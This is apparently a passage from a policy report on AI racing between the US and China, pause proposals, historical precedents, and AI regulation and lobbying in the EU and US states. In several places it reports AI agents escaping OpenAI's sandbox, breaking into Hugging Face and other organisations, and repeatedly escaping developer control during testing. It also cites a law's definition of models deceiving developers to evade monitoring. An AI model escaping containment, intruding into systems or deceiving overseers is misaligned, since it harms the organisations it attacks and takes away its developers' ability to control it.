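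Chinese companies could close the gap even if their government has no plan to dominate the world. They want customers, and Wu's roadmap shows at least one of them talks openly about superintelligence. So the argument by Rendall and colleagues is more relevant to how Beijing would respond to an American offer than to whether Chinese models would keep improving. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing in earnest if it came to believe the United States already was.

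The "triple risk" in Rendall and colleagues' title consists of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The risk of war follows partly from Trump's premise that whoever wins AI wins everything, since a country about to lose would then have a strong reason to attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would attack now, because both have nuclear weapons and many politicians think of superintelligence as science fiction. That could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They add that Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

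Their view of the third risk depends mainly on the objection's second claim, that losing to China would be worse than the danger of racing. They quote a 2025 warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as people once used the slogan "better dead than Red" to justify risking nuclear war. If both governments reason this way, each adds to a danger that neither would choose to create alone.

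Rendall and colleagues suggest that some safety work can succeed even without an agreement. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An alignment method could be harder to share, because it might also make a model more useful.

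### Slowing down while widening the lead

Amodei answers the objection by proposing to slow down and hold China back at the same time. He would restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, act against distillation and make it harder to steal models. In its essay on the world in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies hold a "substantial lead" in it. If China has fewer chips, its developers progress more slowly, so American developers can slow down for longer before China catches up.

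Sinha sees a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. He regards Amodei's September essay as a plan for the Subversion case, in which the leader pauses, the follower keeps going, and the leader tries to shut the follower out. He argues that Subversion ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. Mowshowitz supports export controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but thinks describing the situation in aggressively adversarial terms won't lead to good outcomes.

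The formulas partly support Sinha. As the gap widens, the harm from a catastrophe must be greater before the follower will join a pause, because a pausing follower would probably lose. The threshold is 1.6 if the states are equal, 3.6 if the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, and 4.1 if that lead doubles.

A wider lead makes an agreement slightly harder to reach, but it also makes a pause by the leader safer if the follower refuses to join. Suppose the leader pauses and the follower races. With the smaller of the two leads, the follower has a 38 percent chance of winning, so the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent of that, or 5.7 percent. With the doubled lead, the follower's chance of winning falls to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 1.1 percent. If both raced, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 percent with either lead. This assumes that only the winner's AI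 can cause a catastrophe, which is doubtful, since a follower could lose control of a weaker model or catch up later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if China does not attack before the United States wins the race, and if Washington cares about safety afterwards. They doubt that the Trump administration cares about safety, and they fear that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. The objection about Washington's commitment to safety applies equally to Amodei's plan, because a lead gains time for safety work only if somebody decides to slow down. Bessent also wants the lead, but he sees it as a reason for American companies to keep going.

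Chip controls may also become less effective as China replaces American hardware. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the controls could stay effective for as long as the slowdown Amodei wants, but they would be less useful for a moratorium that lasted decades.

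### What the two governments have said and done

The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, rejected Amodei's September essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as Alberto quotes it. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants democratic countries to agree among themselves first and to restrict China's access to chips in the meantime. But a newspaper's attack on one company's essay is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept from the US government.

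The US and Chinese governments were already preparing to talk about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. China's State Council published almost the same text the next day but called the talks an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents the governments would report or what they would disclose.

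Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

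Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange wouldn't slow either country down, but it would be useful for a later agreement, because a limit on dangerous capabilities requires both sides to measure them in a similar way.

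Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent was also leading the American side of the AI talks at the time.

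The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Xi nevertheless asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is some evidence against the claim that chip controls destroy the trust an agreement needs, since China kept talking days after a new restriction. But Beijing gives up very little by talking. A harder test would be for Washington to ask China to accept a limit on its own models while denying it chips.

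The main result on AI was an understanding that humans should take part in any major military action. Bessent announced it on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held the session that both governments had promised for November.

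Trump's position had shifted a little by then. Frudd reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" but also repeated that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Neither government has offered to limit how fast its companies develop AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

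### How long could the United States slow down alone?

The length of a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead depends on its lead and on how much faster China would be moving. If the lead amounts to L months of progress at the normal American pace, and the two countries advance at speeds of c (China) and u (the United States) compared with that pace, China catches up after

L / (c − u) months.

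If China kept going at the normal pace, American developers with a seven-month lead could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 months before China caught up. Either way, they would end up seven months behind their original schedule. The table uses the earlier estimates of the lead, which measure different things.

| Estimate of the American lead | Months at a standstill | Months at half speed |
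|---|---|---|
| 2 months (the low end of Raschka's range for open-weight models) | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 7 | 14 |
| 9 months (Epoch AI's average plus ChinaTalk's adjustment) | 9 | 18 |
| 12 months (the high end of Amodei's range) | 12 | 24 |

These are upper limits on how long a pause could last if it ended when the countries were level. A government that wanted to keep some of its lead would have to end the pause earlier, and developers would need time to restart large training runs.

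The estimates could also understate how long China would need to reach the present American level, because they measure how long ago American models reached China's present level. If the leading American companies had all doubled their pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, and Chinese ones hadn't, China would need about 14 months to cover seven months of recent American progress. Chinese developers who learn from American models through distillation would also have less to copy during a pause, and might slow down as they approached the frontier.

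The available time could also be shorter than estimated. Chinese companies may keep their best models in-house too, and a theft of American model weights could close the gap in a day. Benchmarks could miss either side's advantage in the abilities that matter most, such as automating AI research.

Anthropic's six-week delay fits within even the shortest estimate in the table, so fear of China is a poor reason to oppose a pause of that length across the American industry. A six-month pause would barely fit within Epoch AI's average, and the year or two that Amodei wants would exceed it.

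## What have treaties, laws and public pressure achieved so far?

Scientists and governments have held back dangerous technologies before, once through a treaty that is still in force after more than 60 years. But the main laws on frontier AI developers are so new that even a good one may not yet have had time to change what companies do.

### Pauses by scientists and funders

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria with tumour virus genes or new antibiotic resistance could escape from a laboratory and infect people. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger.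 In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made such precautions a condition of its grants.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause. Few groups could do the experiments, their members knew one another, and anyone who ignored the request risked trouble with journals and funders. No violation is known. The later NIH rules were harder to follow. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it then destroyed the clones and repeated the work.

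As in 1974, a small group of experts has raised the alarm about its own field, and only a few organisations can do the most dangerous work. But the biologists were competing mainly for discoveries, and Homeland Security Newswire argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. The biologists also had precautions ready, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to contain its agents in the same way, but they escaped from it.

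In October 2014, the US government imposed another pause in biology by stopping new funding for gain-of-function experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. A series of accidents at federal laboratories had come to light that summer. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing each risky project.

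Officials enforced the pause by reading grant proposals and deciding which ones it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that a plan to build hybrid bat coronaviruses, partly in Wuhan, fell outside the pause, but it required the researchers to stop if a hybrid grew much faster than its parent virus. An agency enforcing Amodei's waiting period would face a similar problem in deciding whether a model was "much more capable" than the last one. The pause also didn't bind laboratories that used private or foreign money. That gap would be far larger in AI, because frontier developers get their money from customers and investors.

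### A treaty limited to what rivals could see

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without an agreed inspection system. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the others followed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three countries signed on 5 August 1963, has done much better. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Sinha points out in his New Indian Express column that the treaty left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

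The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by sampling the air for radioactive debris and watching from satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. The treaty also lasted because its members gave up little. They moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued.

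The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is an encouraging precedent for AI agreements because bitter rivals signed it within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and it survived even though two nuclear powers did not join. But a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect, whereas Sinha notes that a data centre training a more capable model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

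For AI, a partial ban might limit the release of new models, since anyone can see a release. Like the nuclear powers, developers could then continue the work out of sight, inside their own companies, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

### When a company certifies its own product

Boeing launched the 737 Max in 2011, nine months after Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient rival. The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing didn't describe this software in the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, but the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

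Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft. The US grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. Regulators could easily tell whether airlines were obeying, because nobody can fly an airliner in secret. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

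AI developers likewise know far more about their products than any regulator, and an evaluator who depends on a developer for work could find it as hard to object as Boeing's own staff did. The United States is also less prepared for a dangerous model than for a dangerous aircraft. The FAA had decades of technical standards and clear authority to ground the 737 Max, while no federal agency has comparable authority over an AI model. Regulators could still ground the aircraft after two crashes, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

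### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

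No pause followed the letter. Within six months, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he also criticised the letter, and nothing suggests that the letter changed OpenAI's schedule.

The request was poorly suited to a race between AI developers. Only OpenAI was known to have a model as powerful as GPT-4, so its rivals could have complied with the pause and still spent the six months catching up. The letter called for a verifiable pause but assigned no one to verify it. Companies that ignored it faced no penalty, whereas a biologist who ignored Berg's request could have lost a grant.

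The letter may have helped make catastrophic risk a respectable subject for politicians. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also drawing attention to AI then, so the letter's contribution is plausible but undocumented.

### Pressure from inside the companies

The July 2026 statement asking for tools to pace AI development came from the companies' own staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

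They agreed that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them, that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that there was no good way for everyone to slow down together. They didn't agree that anyone should slow down yet, and their personal comments differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

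They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever thought pacing would work only if it was international, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

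So many signatures make it harder for a company to claim that only outsiders are worried. Schulman signed partly to let people know that others also saw a possible need for coordination. That knowledge could matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that expect each other to race may race even when both would gain from pacing. But there is no documented case of a developer slowing down because of the statement. Its signatories asked for new tools, and signing didn't commit their employers to anything.

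Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (reporter.gr) reports that he still considered Anthropic's efforts sincere, but had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

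Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*.

Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have influenced him or made him publish sooner, but he had already signed the July statement, and the summer's break-ins gave him other reasons to write. Coxon didn't expect his departure to slow the race. A company can replace one researcher, and if the most worried people leave, those who remain may be less likely to object. Coxon was more hopeful about agreements among American developers, which he thought the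 Hugging Face attack had made more feasible (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates his posts).

Employees have changed a large company's plans when they made a specific demand together. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Giving up one fairly small contract cost Google much less than slowing the development of its main models would.

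### What the European Union can now ask

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

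Less than a month later, the Commission's AI Office sent its first legally binding requests for information. In some, it asked developers about the safety and security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the training data summaries the law required, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

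In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations, and both companies replied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials were planning formal proceedings but might wait until January.

Since August, developers have had to answer an EU regulator that can fine them for false information. There is no evidence yet that the EU's powers have made a developer delay a model or change how it trains one. Companies may be doing more testing to avoid a fine, but their published frameworks don't show how much they would have done without that threat.

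Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers a model that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out and affected the EU market. On that interpretation, the law would cover an internal model only after the developer had failed to contain it. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, in which the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

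### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after lawmakers weakened it in response to industry lobbying. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

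*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the state checks their claims. Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

The documented effect of SB 53 is mostly on companies' written policies. Anthropic wrote a framework specifically to comply with the law. The leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but before SB 53, breaking one could damage only their reputation. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 couldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

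SB 53 did badly in its first big test, when California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024. Even OpenAI asked California in August to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

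California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied on much older laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant and take any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

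No court has ruled on the case, but the investigation has produced new information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with material it had already published. A law requiring companies to report loss of control even when no one is hurt could have given the state this information without a subpoena.

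The lawsuit can't have caused OpenAI's pause in August, because Bonta didn't announce his investigation until September. The company may have expected legal trouble, but the break-in alone was reason enough to pause.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers have had to register with the state since November. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The shorter deadline would help officials only if the law covered the incident.

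The Illinois law adds outside audits, which could reveal that a company isn't following its own framework. Readers can't tell this from the published document. So far, the only clear change from either law is registration in New York. Developers may already be preparing for the audits and the shorter deadline, but nobody has documented what they are doing differently.

### The White House Accord

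The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Neither Microsoft, which also trains its own models, nor any Chinese company signed.

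The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments:

- Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and will ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
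- An independent auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the work and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it isn't legally binding. It sets no penalty, and no agency is responsible for inspecting the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide with that auditor what to test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so it would benefit from stricter requirements.

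A broken promise could still have legal consequences. As part of its case against OpenAI, California argues that the company made misleading statements about its safeguards. A state might be able to use the same argument against a company that claimed to follow the accord and didn't, though the argument would be weakest where the accord is vague.

None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may train new models. The accord contains no waiting period, computing cap or capability threshold. A company is supposed to fix any fault an auditor finds, but the accord doesn't require it to stop training in the meantime.

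The companies made the commitments more specific on 3 December, when they met members of Trump's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

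Hiring an auditor would be a bigger change for xAI than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which had both promised to admit outside evaluators before the accord existed. xAI had disclosed much less about its safety work. If it hires a demanding auditor and fixes the problems the auditor finds, the accord will have led a developer to take a precaution it might otherwise have skipped. Amodei called the accord "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become law.

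## What have AI companies lobbied for and against?

Most frontier developers say they want regulation, but several have lobbied to weaken or stop bills that would have regulated them. They also disagree with each other. Anthropic has backed state laws that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed, and OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In the United States, the longest dispute is over federal preemption, in which a national law stops states from making their own rules on the same matter.

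### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. In 2022, EU governments considered extending some of those duties to general-purpose models, because customers could use them for high-risk purposes. In a paper that September, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that chose to use a model for a high-risk purpose.

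In November 2023, after lobbying by European developers including Mistral, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose AI models. EU negotiators reached a compromise a month later. Developers of all general-purpose models have transparency duties, but the duties on serious risks generally apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's models were therefore regulated, though not under the high-risk label. When the EU published a voluntary code on how to comply in July 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

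### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was much stricter than the California law that followed it. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut a model down completely, and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

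OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it could drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, because they could be liable for what other people did with the models.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed it. It objected to a new state agency for frontier models and to penalties before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported the bill even though he owned an AI company. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky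 settings.

### The attempt to stop state laws

In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI rules to a budget bill. Marcus's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* quotes the text, which barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The bill included no federal rules to replace the state ones. OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House in March for relief from state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the ban.

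Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in a newspaper article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued AI would change too much in ten years and asked for a national transparency standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that the leading state proposals went far beyond transparency and included audits, liability and criminal penalties, according to Reason. Several Republican governors also wanted the ban removed. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, according to the ACLU.

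Republicans tried again that November by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*), but that failed too. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding broadband money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

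xAI soon had the federal government on its side in court. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and within days a court had blocked enforcement, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In May, Colorado replaced the act with a law that kept disclosure and record-keeping but dropped the duty of care and the risk assessments, according to lockestep1776, in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*. The Colorado act had little to do with catastrophic risk, but states that pass frontier laws may now expect similar lawsuits.

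### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required developers to publish safety frameworks, as the leading ones already did. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz argued against separate state rules, and Meta set up a political committee in California that summer. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

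New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that smaller companies might face large fines over technicalities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to changes that dropped the prohibition, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and brought most of the text into line with California's. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

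CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that already published a safety framework gave up little by supporting such a law, so Anthropic's endorsements are weak evidence that it would accept burdensome rules.

Companies also complain that state laws differ. For example, a developer covered by both laws has to meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. That is inconvenient, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can manage it. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the states are in practice setting national standards rather than creating an unworkable patchwork.

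### The federal bills of 2026

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) found that Congress seldom overrides state technology laws without replacing them with a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. By 2026, AI companies had come close to sharing that fear. In May, policy analysts said large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for one federal standard (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). On 2 June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

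Two days later, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

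In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls this the best federal framework yet proposed (Bullock, 2026). Its main advantage is that a federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and safety plans. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and California has no realistic way to make xAI improve it. But he opposed the draft as written, because courts would probably read the preemption as covering more than the three state laws on frontier safety. More than 200 state legislators, almost half of them Republicans, signed a letter against the draft.

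The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, but that no part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Other members of Congress wanted more direct controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Senator Mark Warner proposed a framework for testing models before deployment and that two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

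Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had said in June that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the measures Anthropic was proposing. Even then, it said, preemption should cover only specific functions, such as testing frontier models for catastrophic risk.

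On 16 October, Politico published details of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results, give independent evaluators access and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other federal agency could halt the model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

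Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. It appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. The judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the text listed nothing to weigh against it. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and so, by the company's own test, should not have preempted anything. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects these objections and concludes that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

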